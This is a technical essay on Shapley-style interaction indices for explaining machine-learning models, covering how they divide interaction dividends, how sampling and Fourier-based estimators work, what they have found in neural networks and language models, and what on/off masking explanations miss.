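Single features get negative scores, even though no feature ever lowers this model's output, because the pair scores add up to more than the prediction. The six pairs total 2 with n-Shapley values and 1.8 with Faith-Shap, so the single-feature scores have to offset the excess.

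Adding up the scores inside a coalition gives an approximation of the model's output for that coalition:

| Features present | Model's output | n-Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No set of scores for features and pairs can reproduce this model exactly. Faith-Shap is defined to minimize the weighted squared error, which is 0.138 here, and n-Shapley values come close at 0.146. Shapley-Taylor's error is larger, at 0.271, mostly because it predicts 0.5 for coalitions of three features.

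### Rules for dividing a dividend

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain how such indices are related. Any game is a sum of simple games, one for each group $T$, in which the coalitions that contain all of $T$ are worth $m(T)$ and the others are worth 0. A linear index is therefore completely determined by what it does with each of these simple games, that is, by the share of $T$'s dividend that it gives to each group. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this to characterize several on/off indices, including the Shapley value and Shapley-Taylor, each as the only linear index with its particular rule of division. (They extend the approach to continuous inputs, where dividends become "synergy functions", and to methods based on gradients.)

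The axioms then constrain how each dividend is divided. Efficiency requires the shares of each dividend to add up to 1. The dummy axiom allows shares only for groups inside $T$, and symmetry requires equal shares for groups of the same size inside $T$. All three repairs assign the whole dividend of a group of size $k$ or less to that group. They differ only in how they divide the dividends of larger groups, which have no score of their own.

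With $k = 2$, the formulas above divide the dividend of a group of $t$ features, where $t$ is at least 3, as follows:

| Index | Share of each pair | Share of each feature | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | $\frac{1}{t-1}$ | $\frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{t}{2}$ |
| Shapley-Taylor | $\frac{2}{t(t-1)}$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| Faith-Shap | $\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$ | $-\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$ | $\frac{3(t-1)}{t+1}$ |

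For a group of three, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give the same shares, so four is the smallest group size at which all three indices differ. As the group grows, the pairs' total increases without limit under n-Shapley values but stays below 3 under Faith-Shap.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe another rule, Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to its own results. They modify it so that groups of up to $k$ features keep their own dividends. With $k = 2$, the modified rule divides the dividend of a larger group of $t$ features by giving $2/t^2$ to each pair and $1/t^2$ to each feature. In the four-feature example, each pair gets 1/8 and each feature gets 1/16. No share is negative, and the shares of the six pairs and four features also total 1.

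For single features, Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a family of such rules called the Harsanyi set, in which the Shapley value is the equal split. Its rules must all give non-negative shares. If interaction indices had to meet the same requirement, Shapley-Taylor and Recursive Shapley would qualify, but n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap would not.

These indices therefore differ in how they divide the dividends. They all use the same 16 model outputs, so running the model again could not show whether a pair's score should be 0.3 or 1/6. If we split every pair's score equally between its two members, each feature's total is 1/4 under every index, which is its Shapley value. The total equals the Shapley value in every game, because of linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. The indices differ only in how much of that total they count as the feature's own and how much as joint.

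The three repairs coincide if no group of more than $k$ features has a dividend. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for models with no interactions among more than $k$ features, when absence is marginal, or when it is conditional and the features are independent. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) goes too far in stating that the pair scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap involve only the pair's own dividend. In the four-feature example, all pairs have a dividend of 0, yet both indices give them all positive scores.

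### The case for each index

With $k = 2$, the pair scores of all three indices are weighted averages of mixed differences, and the weights can help in choosing an index. In a four-feature game, none, one or both of the features outside a pair can be present. The n-Shapley values give these three cases equal weight. Shapley-Taylor gives them weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which puts more weight on small coalitions, while Faith-Shap gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

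The argument for Shapley-Taylor is that large interactions do not distort the scores of small groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is 0 or 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$, as one might expect. The other two repairs give each feature $1 - c/6$ and each pair $c/2$, so a feature's score becomes negative once $c$ exceeds 6, even though the feature raises the output in every coalition. (The paper itself prints $1 - c/3$ for the adjusted feature scores, but with that value the total would be wrong.)

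The indices differ even more on majority voting, where a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, the same scores they give a model that averages its features. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that majority voting is all interaction, since no single feature is enough to make the output 1.

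However, Shapley-Taylor's scores for small groups ignore everything that happens in larger coalitions. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with eleven people working on a task that requires at least two. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so all eleven together produce 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that people work better together. The pair score is positive because Shapley-Taylor gives heavy weight to the jump in output from 0 to 1.9 when a second person joins. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, the full group produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, although groups of two to ten people still produce something.

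So the case for Faith-Shap is strongest when someone wants to predict what the model would do with some features removed, at least if its weights reflect the coalitions of interest. Tsai and colleagues also found that, on short film reviews, estimating Faith-Shap to a set accuracy took 887 model runs on average, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. That advantage probably matters less now, because the estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues uses every model run to update all the scores for any of these indices. Its estimates also add up to the exact total for Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values, but not for Faith-Shap.

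The n-Shapley values suit someone who already accepts the axioms of the Shapley interaction index, because the largest groups keep their scores from that index and only the smaller groups' scores change. However, these corrections can be very large. If a model outputs 1 only when all twelve of its features are present, the scores of the pairs total 6 and those of the single features total −5.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing one to suit the purpose. They suggest that a rule like Shapley-Taylor's, which passes large dividends only to groups of size $k$, may suit a search for strong interactions of exactly that size.

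### Reporting the dividends themselves

One way to avoid the choice is to set $k = d$ and report every dividend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, when every group gets a score, only the dividends satisfy efficiency, the dummy axiom, a weak form of linearity and the condition that a group scores 0 if its members have no effect while all other features are absent. The dividends give the clearest explanation of the four-feature example, with a single score of 1 for the group of four.

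The drawback is that a model with 20 features has 1,048,575 dividends, compared with 210 scores for individual features and pairs. A short list is enough if nearly all the dividends are zero, but Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income from ten features relied on interactions among very large groups of features.

Dividends of large groups are also hard to estimate when features are removed by averaging over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose output switches between 0 and 1 from square to square, so that its only interaction involves all the features it uses. With three features, enough samples gave a precise estimate. With seven, the interaction was easy to detect, but even a million samples were too few to measure it precisely. With too few samples, false interactions appeared among smaller groups. A fixed baseline avoids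 sampling error because it needs no averaging.

An option that needs less computation is to compare the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores for pairs. If they differ, the model has interactions among three or more features, and the pair scores depend on how each index divides those interactions among pairs. Agreement is weaker evidence that such interactions are absent, since the effects of several large groups can cancel out.

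A model can be easy to understand even if it has a long list of dividends. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar cases in the training data, had very high degrees of interaction, but showing those cases is enough to explain their predictions.

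## What interaction indices have found in neural networks

Exact interaction scores require the model's output for every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. At ten model runs per second, an input with 20 features takes about 29 hours and one with 30 features takes more than three years. There are also many groups to score, since 100 words form 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five words. Most of what researchers know about interactions in neural networks therefore comes from estimates, which they usually check by masking features and running the model again.

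### Estimating scores from a sample of coalitions

Archipelago, an early shortcut that Michael Tsang, Sirisha Rambhatla and Yan Liu published in 2020, computes a pair's mixed difference in only two cases, with all other features absent and with all of them present, then averages the squares. For all pairs of 20 features, this takes 422 model runs instead of about a million. Squaring also stops opposite signs from cancelling. In the function $2x_1x_2 - 4x_1x_2x_3$, features 1 and 2 have a Shapley interaction index of zero but an Archipelago score of 4. However, the method misses any interaction that appears only when some but not all of the other features are present, and its detection score does not separate synergy from redundancy.

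Tsang and colleagues compared their explanations with those of several other methods, including the Shapley interaction index, partly by checking scores for phrases in film reviews against human ratings. A good match supports an explanation only if the network responds to the wording of reviews as people do.

Newer estimators sample many coalitions and so approximate the full average that defines the index. SHAP-IQ starts by writing a pair's index as one long sum over all coalitions $T$:

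$$I(\{i,j\}) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \pm\, w(T)\, v(T), \qquad w(T) = \frac{s!\,(d-s-2)!}{(d-1)!},$$

where $s$ is the number of features in $T$ other than $i$ and $j$. The sign is plus if $T$ contains both members of the pair or neither, and minus if it contains exactly one. In its basic form, the estimator then works as follows:

1. Draw a coalition $T$ at random, with a known probability $p(T)$.
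2. Run the model on it to get $v(T)$.
3. For every pair, multiply $v(T)$ by $\pm w(T)/p(T)$.
4. Repeat, and average the results for each pair.

In the three-feature game from the first section, every weight is 1/2. If all eight coalitions are equally likely, each draw adds plus or minus four times the output to each pair's running total. Features 1 and 2 together are worth 4, so drawing that coalition adds 16 to the total for their pair and subtracts 16 from the totals for the other two pairs. One model run therefore updates every score. An older sampler draws random orderings of the features, and each ordering updates only the pairs that are adjacent in it, which with 20 features is 19 of the 190 pairs.

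The drawback is noise. For features 1 and 2, the contributions range from −4 to 16 around a true index of 1.5, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 5,600 draws. SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by grouping coalitions by size and by which members of the pair they contain, averaging within each group, and then combining the averages. In this small game, each group holds a single coalition, so the estimate is exact once every coalition has been drawn.

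Another option is regression, as in KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator for single features. KernelSHAP runs the model on sampled coalitions and finds the scores whose sums best match the outputs. With the right weights on coalitions of different sizes, the best fit to all coalitions gives the Shapley values. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that pairwise Shapley interaction indices also solve a least-squares problem. The resulting approximation of the model's output on each coalition is the sum of the n-Shapley values of the features and pairs in that coalition.

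In the three-feature game, the output is 1 when only feature 1 is present. Its Shapley value gives an estimate of 5/3, while the approximation with pairwise interactions gives 7/6. Adding these interactions reduces the largest error over all coalitions from 2/3 to 1/6. Fumagalli and colleagues found their regression method, KernelSHAP-IQ, more accurate than existing samplers in their experiments, but for groups of three or more features its theory rests on a conjecture that they tested only numerically. The shapiq package includes KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ.

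### Finding interactions in long texts

All of these estimators score every group up to the chosen size, which limits them to short inputs. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX for texts of up to about a thousand words, assuming that only a few groups matter. It searches for large Fourier coefficients. A group's Banzhaf interaction index is its Fourier coefficient multiplied by $(-2)^g$, where $g$ is the size of the group. In the three-feature game, the pair of features 1 and 2 has a Banzhaf index of 1.5 and a Fourier coefficient of 0.375.

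SPEX first assigns each feature a random selection of eight imaginary switches. The feature is present or absent depending on whether an even or odd number of its switches are on. The eight switches have 256 settings, so SPEX runs the model 256 times. A standard calculation turns the outputs into 256 numbers, each the sum of the coefficients of many groups. If only a few groups have large coefficients, most of the sums contain at most one large coefficient.

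SPEX then finds out which group a large coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of features switched to the opposite state, which reverses the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched features. For example, features 1 and 2 have a mixed difference of $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$ when feature 3 is absent, and swapping the two states of feature 1 turns this into $1 - 0 - 4 + 1 = -2$. After several such changes, the pattern of signs identifies the group.

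For a text of a thousand words, switching one feature at a time would require a thousand repeats. SPEX instead takes its sets from an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy channels. For inputs with 974 to 1,992 features, 55 sets are enough, and the code can still identify a group when smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. SPEX runs this procedure with three different random wirings. When it finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which can reveal more groups.

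SPEX uses a total of 43,008 model runs for the longest texts and 16,128 for inputs of 8 to 11 features. Since 11 features have only 2,048 coalitions, running the model on every coalition would take fewer runs, so SPEX makes sense only for longer inputs.

#### How well the scores predict masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested how well the interactions predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table gives results for a DistilBERT sentiment model on film reviews. LIME, a common method, gives each word one score. The pair method is the equal-weight polynomial fit behind the Banzhaf index, with terms for single words and pairs.

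| Words in the review | SPEX | Words and pairs | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | too slow | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 |

So interactions account for a substantial part of how this model responds to masking. But SPEX is not clearly more accurate than simpler methods where those are feasible. When a small Llama model answered questions using passages of 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX scored 0.57 and the pair method scored 0.59.

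Shapley values did terribly on this test, with an $R^2$ of −6.77 for reviews of 256 to 511 words. I think this result reflects the test as much as it reflects Shapley values. SPEX and LIME learn from random maskings, and the test uses more maskings of the same kind. In a 500-word review, about 98% of random maskings hide between 45% and 55% of the words.

No one writes text like that, and a high score gives little information about the effect of deleting one word or rewriting a sentence. Shapley values are weighted toward very small and very large coalitions, which the test almost never includes.

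Two of Kang and colleagues' other checks rely less on random masking. In HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched those labels better than the strongest three-way interactions from two other indices. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. However, if a model answers from memory, a correct explanation of its behaviour will not match the labels.

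The other check uses a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The models had to judge as true or false the claim that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

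A small Llama model correctly answered a puzzle about whether to pull a lever only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's final sentence, which warns that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives another reason not to pull the lever and so should have helped. The result comes from a single puzzle, but it is more convincing than another prediction about half-masked text because the shortened puzzle is ordinary English.

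#### Using decision trees to save model runs

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model runs about tenfold for the same accuracy. They noticed that when a group of features has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of these smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

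ProxySPEX runs the model on random maskings and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, of which about 200 are usually enough. For a 300-word text, the experiments used about 4,900 to 19,700 model runs. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new maskings roughly 15% to 25% more accurately than a method that gives each feature one score. It reduced computing time about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, which was less than the reduction in model runs.

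Trees suit this pattern because they choose one feature at a time. If a feature has some effect alone, a tree can split on it first and then find the features it interacts with. A tree has no useful first split for the network from the first section that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on, because splitting on either feature leaves the average output at 0.5.

Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by planting interactions that were known in advance. The trees beat the other models tested when every smaller group inside a planted group also had an effect, but did poorly on a function made of ten random groups of five features with no smaller effects. ProxySPEX would therefore be poorly suited to a network with many interactions of that kind, and low accuracy on new maskings would be a sign of the problem.

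The pattern Butler and colleagues found also does not mean that small groups matter by themselves. The four-feature model from the previous section has a single non-zero dividend, for the group of four, but it has 16 Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of the features, each of size 1/16. By Butler and colleagues' measure, this model is perfectly hierarchical, even though no group of one, two or three features has any effect when the others are absent.

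### Exact scores and guaranteed bounds

The structure of some networks makes exact calculation feasible. A graph network, for instance, can take a molecule as input, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In each layer, a node receives information only from its neighbours, so after two layers it depends only on atoms at most two bonds away. If the network then adds up the results for all the nodes, a group of atoms can have a non-zero dividend only if it fits inside one node's two-bond neighbourhood.

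With two layers, each atom in a chain of 30 has a neighbourhood of at most five atoms, which form at most 32 coalitions. The interactions therefore take at most 960 model runs to compute, compared with about a billion for all coalitions of the 30 atoms. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* reports 7,693 runs for a real molecule with 30 atoms. The network correctly predicted that the molecule causes mutations, and the interactions highlighted its nitro groups, which chemists already associate with that effect. The shortcut fails when the network's final step is itself a nonlinear network, because distant atoms can then interact there.

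*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) instead trains a compact substitute whose structure follows the graph, and calculates the substitute's scores exactly. On molecules small enough to check, the substitute's Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the true ones after as few as 50 model runs. Cosine similarity compares the relative sizes of the scores and ignores their overall scale. Any interaction that the substitute fails to learn will also be missing from its scores.

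For ordinary networks, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds. It uses verification software, which can bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs without trying each one. The method bounds a feature's marginal contribution over a large set of coalitions, then splits the set and bounds each part more tightly.

In the three-feature game, feature 1 adds between 1 and 3 to every coalition, so its Shapley value lies between 1 and 3. Splitting the coalitions by whether feature 2 is present gives two halves of equal weight. Feature 1 always adds 1 in the half without feature 2, and between 2 and 3 in the other half. Averaging the two halves narrows the bounds to 1.5 and 2, and the true value is 5/3. Enough splits always give the exact value, though the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

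These bounds cover only single features. The same approach could probably bound an interaction index, since a mixed difference is also a combination of network outputs, but the bounds may be looser because it combines four outputs instead of two. Researchers can use the single-feature bounds to check estimators on larger inputs without relying on masking tests. The bounds show whether an estimate is close to the index, but not whether the index is a good explanation.

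### Interactions between text and images

In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between two kinds of input. They used film posters with plot summaries, app screenshots with simplified layouts, and tweets with images. Fixed pre-trained networks turned every image patch and word piece into a vector, and these vectors were the players. To make a player absent, they set its vector to zero.

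Kim and colleagues trained a network on top of these vectors, with separate parts for synergy, redundancy and evidence from one input. For the synergy part, they estimated the Shapley interaction index of each pair from just four random coalitions of other features. They considered only pairs of features that already looked important, since scoring every combination of patch and word would have taken too much computation.

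They created a different score for redundancy because a negative mixed difference can mean either that each feature can replace the other or that the two cancel out, as in a network that outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is on. If each feature alone raises the output by 1, the new score is 1 for perfect substitutes and 0 for features that cancel out completely.

To test the interaction index, Kim and colleagues took the top 10% of features from each input, formed all pairs across the two inputs and masked 5% of those pairs. They compared masking the pairs with the highest index to masking random pairs from the same pool:

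| Task and measure | Nothing masked | Random pairs | Highest-index pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre (F1 score) | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| App screen type (accuracy) | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.480 |
| Hate speech in tweets (accuracy) | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that masking the highest-index pairs did more damage on all three datasets, but their numbers do not support this for tweets, where the two results are practically equal. The difference is small for films and larger for app screens, but the app-screen result comes from a single trained network, and accuracy on that task had a standard deviation of about two percentage points across training runs.

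The redundancy score did somewhat better. On all three datasets, masking its highest-ranked pairs did more damage than masking random pairs, by 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

Masking a pair of features also removes what each contributes alone, so a large drop may not come from their interaction. Masking the same number of pairs can also mask different numbers of features, because several pairs can share a word or patch. A more direct test would use new examples and compare the drop from masking both features with the drops from masking each one separately. The results would still describe a network that Kim and colleagues trained to separate synergy from redundancy, and ordinary transformers may behave differently.

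### The interaction bottleneck

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) study how the interaction between two features depends on the number of other features present. They call this number the order of the interaction, so a high-order interaction still involves only two features, but with many others present. For each order $m$, they average the pair's mixed difference over all coalitions of exactly $m$ other features. The Shapley interaction index is the unweighted mean of these averages over all orders.

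Deng and colleagues then took the absolute value of each result and averaged over pairs and inputs. In image, text, 3D-shape and tabular networks, interactions were strong when almost none or almost all of the other features were present, and weak in between. This U-shaped pattern appeared by the tenth round of training and persisted to the end. They conclude that networks have trouble learning interactions of middle order.

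Their proof divides each training update into parts for the different orders. The part for order $m$ involves an average over $\binom{n-2}{m}$ coalitions, where $n$ is the number of features. If the training signals from individual coalitions average to zero, they largely cancel, and the more coalitions there are, the weaker the remaining signal. The predicted learning strength is proportional to

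$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

With 22 features, there is one coalition of order 0 and one of order 20, but there are 184,756 of order 10. The formula gives a strength at order 10 of only 0.1% of the strength at order 0, and at order 20 of only 5%. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues used far fewer features in the formula than the networks have, arguing that many features carry overlapping information. This makes the match weaker evidence for the theory. The square root also requires the signals from different coalitions to be roughly uncorrelated, which is doubtful when the coalitions share many features.

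The U-shape may have a simpler explanation. Deng and colleagues average the mixed differences before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative ones can cancel, as they can in the index itself. Each end of the curve has only one coalition, so nothing can cancel there. The middle may therefore be low because interactions there vary a lot, not because they are weak. Taking absolute values before averaging would help separate the two explanations.

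Deng and colleagues also changed the training objective to strengthen or suppress interactions of particular orders, and attacked the resulting networks with small input changes designed to cause errors. On census data, a five-layer network with high orders suppressed was 42.4% accurate under attack, compared with 38.2% for an ordinary network and 7.3% for one with low orders suppressed. In image networks, suppressing high orders narrowed the gap between training and test loss, while suppressing low orders widened it.

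These experiments show that the training changes have an effect, but the interactions may not be the cause. The new objectives work by changing the network's outputs on masked inputs, which could affect its robustness in other ways.

The curve also depends on masked inputs. An image with half its patches replaced by average values is unlike anything in normal training data, so the middle of the curve may partly reflect how networks handle damaged images. Even at the middle orders, each patch is either fully visible or fully replaced, so the curve doesn't show how a network responds when every patch is at half strength.

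## What is lost when every feature is either on or off

A network with two hidden units is enough to show what an explanation can miss when it uses only fully present and fully absent features. The two-unit network computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1) - \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-3),$$

where both features run from 0 to 2. The first unit is a threshold, which keeps the output at 0 until the features sum to 1. The output then rises with the sum until the sum reaches 3. There the second unit switches on and cancels any further rise, so the output stays at 2.

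The linear model $(x_1+x_2)/2$ makes a useful comparison, because its features do not interact at all.

| Input | Two-unit network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) or (1, 2) | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input to explain is (2, 2). The first three rows are the corners, where every feature has either its baseline value or its full value. The two models agree on these rows, so every on/off explanation with this baseline is the same for both. Each feature gets a score of 1, and the pair gets $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$.

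Yet the features of the two-unit network do interact. Raising both from 0 to 1 gives a mixed difference of $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The features are synergistic here because raising only one doesn't get past the threshold. Raising both from 1 to 2 gives $2 - 2 - 2 + 1 = -1$. They are redundant in this range because raising either one alone already brings the output to its maximum.

Mixed differences add up in the same way as areas. The square from (0, 0) to (2, 2) consists of four smaller squares, with mixed differences of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their sum is 0, the same value that the corners of the large square give. This total is correct, but it doesn't show the two opposite interactions. Listing the mixed difference for every coalition of other features would not reveal them either, because there are no other features and the cancellation happens within the pair.

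### The corner argument

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. An on/off explanation depends only on the model's outputs at the corners.
2. Two models can agree at every corner and differ between them.
3. Real models respond to inputs between the corners.

It follows that an on/off explanation omits part of a model's behaviour.

The two-unit network proves the second premise. One can easily make larger examples by adding to any model a function that is zero at the corners and takes arbitrary values in between.

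Treating every feature as either on or off is a problem for a claim by He, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In *Technical Report*, they write a network's output as a sum of AND and OR interactions and claim that this sum captures the network's "complete inference logic". An AND interaction adds its effect when all of its features are present, and an OR interaction does so when at least one is. They base the claim on a theorem guaranteeing that such a sum can match the network's output however one masks the input.

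But the theorem holds for any function. The AND effects can be set equal to the dividends, with no other effects, because the dividends of a coalition's subsets always add up to its worth. For both the two-unit network and the linear model, each feature then has an effect of 1 and the pair has none. The same logical model fits two networks that behave differently, so it can't be the complete logic of both.

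In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) also find that a few interactions are usually enough to predict a network's outputs, although the theorem does not guarantee this. For image networks and language models, they chose ten patches, words or phrases as features, which gives 1,024 masked versions of each input. The 100 strongest of the 2,048 possible AND and OR effects predicted the outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

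Many of the interactions also recur from one input to the next. In 50 photographs of faces with glasses, a list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong ones. So the patterns at the corners, where every feature is either on or off, seem to be a stable property of the networks. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the logical model only at corners.

### Games that average over data

The first premise is true when absence means a fixed baseline, but not when it means averaging over data. With averaging, present features keep their full values, while absent ones take whatever values occur in the data, including intermediate ones.

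Suppose the two features in the data are independent and each is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. For the two-unit network, feature 1 alone then has value $(1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3$, the average output when $x_1 = 2$. Feature 2 alone has the same value, and the empty coalition has value 1. The mixed difference is $2 - 5/3 - 5/3 + 1 = -1/3$. For the linear model it is $2 - 1.5 - 1.5 + 1 = 0$, so this game does distinguish the two models.

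The on/off game still loses information because its four worths summarize nine outputs, and models with different outputs could share those worths. The result also shows only redundancy and misses the synergy at lower activation levels.

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) uses a version of conditional absence that averages over cases similar to the one being explained, without requiring an exact match. This also brings in intermediate values, but like the averages above, it does not show how the output changes as a feature moves from one level to another.

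### How networks respond between the corners

The clearest evidence for the third premise comes from images. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the score that GoogleNet, an object-recognition network, gave to its top label. The score levelled off before full intensity for every image, and at about 20% for most of them. The activations inside the network levelled off too, so the function that turns the final scores into probabilities was not the only cause.

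The experiment shows that the response between black and full brightness is far from linear. It does not prove that looking only at the corners misses interactions, because Sundararajan and colleagues scaled all the pixels together. A model that added up a separate levelling-off curve for each pixel would respond the same way without any interactions. Finding interactions would require brightening parts of the image separately.

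#### Features without a natural middle

The meaning of a middle value is less clear for a word. One can calculate a point halfway between the embeddings of two words, but no text input produces it. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) objects to using points on the straight line between a word's embedding and a baseline embedding, because they need not resemble any real word and the model did not learn to handle them. Its method instead chooses intermediate points close to actual words.

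Models can nevertheless respond to intermediate points in an orderly way. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved an embedding gradually from "apples" to "bananas" and inserted it into questions for Llama 3 and other models from 2023 and 2024. When they asked whether the fruit was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked for its most common colour, several models answered "green" partway along, which nobody could have predicted from the answers at the two ends, "red" and "yellow".

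In another experiment, researchers gave words a fractional duration by scaling how much weight the model's attention puts on them. Llama 3 counted four fruits in a sentence that repeated "apple" four times. As the four words became shorter, its count fell to 3, then 2, then 1. Here the partial levels had much the same effect as removing whole words one by one, so testing only with each word fully present or absent would have been a fair guide.

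These results are evidence that a model's response to partly active features is not just noise. But its response to a blend of "apples" and "bananas" matters little for understanding how it handles the text people actually write. The same is true of blends of categories, such as countries of birth. The argument against testing features only as fully on or off is stronger for features that ordinarily take intermediate values, such as blood pressure or the activation of a unit inside a network. This includes the units inside language models, which are continuous even though words are not.

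Corners, where each feature takes either its input value or its baseline value, can also be unnatural, since mixing the two can create impossible combinations. For images, Sundararajan and Najmi consider the corners less realistic than the points in between. With a black baseline, most corners are patchworks of black and normal pixels, while the points reached by dimming the whole image are darker versions of the same picture.

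### When the corners are enough

The conclusion also depends on the question. If the question is only why the output at (2, 2) is 2 higher than at the baseline, the corners give a reasonable answer. Each feature alone raises the output by 1, and together they raise it by 2. The pair's score of 0 correctly describes these totals, but it is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the network processes the two features separately.

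A well-chosen baseline can make this kind of question more useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone who was denied a loan may want a baseline that matches them on every feature they cannot change, such as age. The explanation then gives credit only to features they can change.

The applicant may also want to know what a small change would do, but the outputs at the corners, where every feature is either on or off, are not enough to determine this. Lowering feature 1 from 2 to 1 while feature 2 stays at 2 has no effect in the two-unit network but lowers the output by 0.5 in the linear model. Feature 1 has a score of 1 in both models.

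In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general limit on attribution methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, models with the same scores can behave in arbitrarily different ways near the input. Without further assumptions, the scores cannot guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a feature raises the output.

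This is a worst-case result, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The result also applies to Integrated Gradients, which does use points between the baseline and the input. So evaluating the model at intermediate points does not solve the problem if the method then reduces everything to one score per feature. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many inputs relevant to that question.

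### Letting the explained input vary

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer a way to describe the whole function with on/off explanations. They keep the baseline fixed but let the input being explained vary. For any input $x$, let $x_T$ be the input that keeps the values of the features in $T$ and sets all others to the baseline. The dividend of a group $S$ then becomes a function of $x$, which they call its synergy function:

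$$\phi_S(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T).$$

For the two-unit network, the pair's synergy function is $f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,0) - f(0,x_2) + f(0,0)$. This function distinguishes the network from the linear model, for which it is 0 everywhere.

| Input explained | Output | Each feature alone | Pair's synergy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
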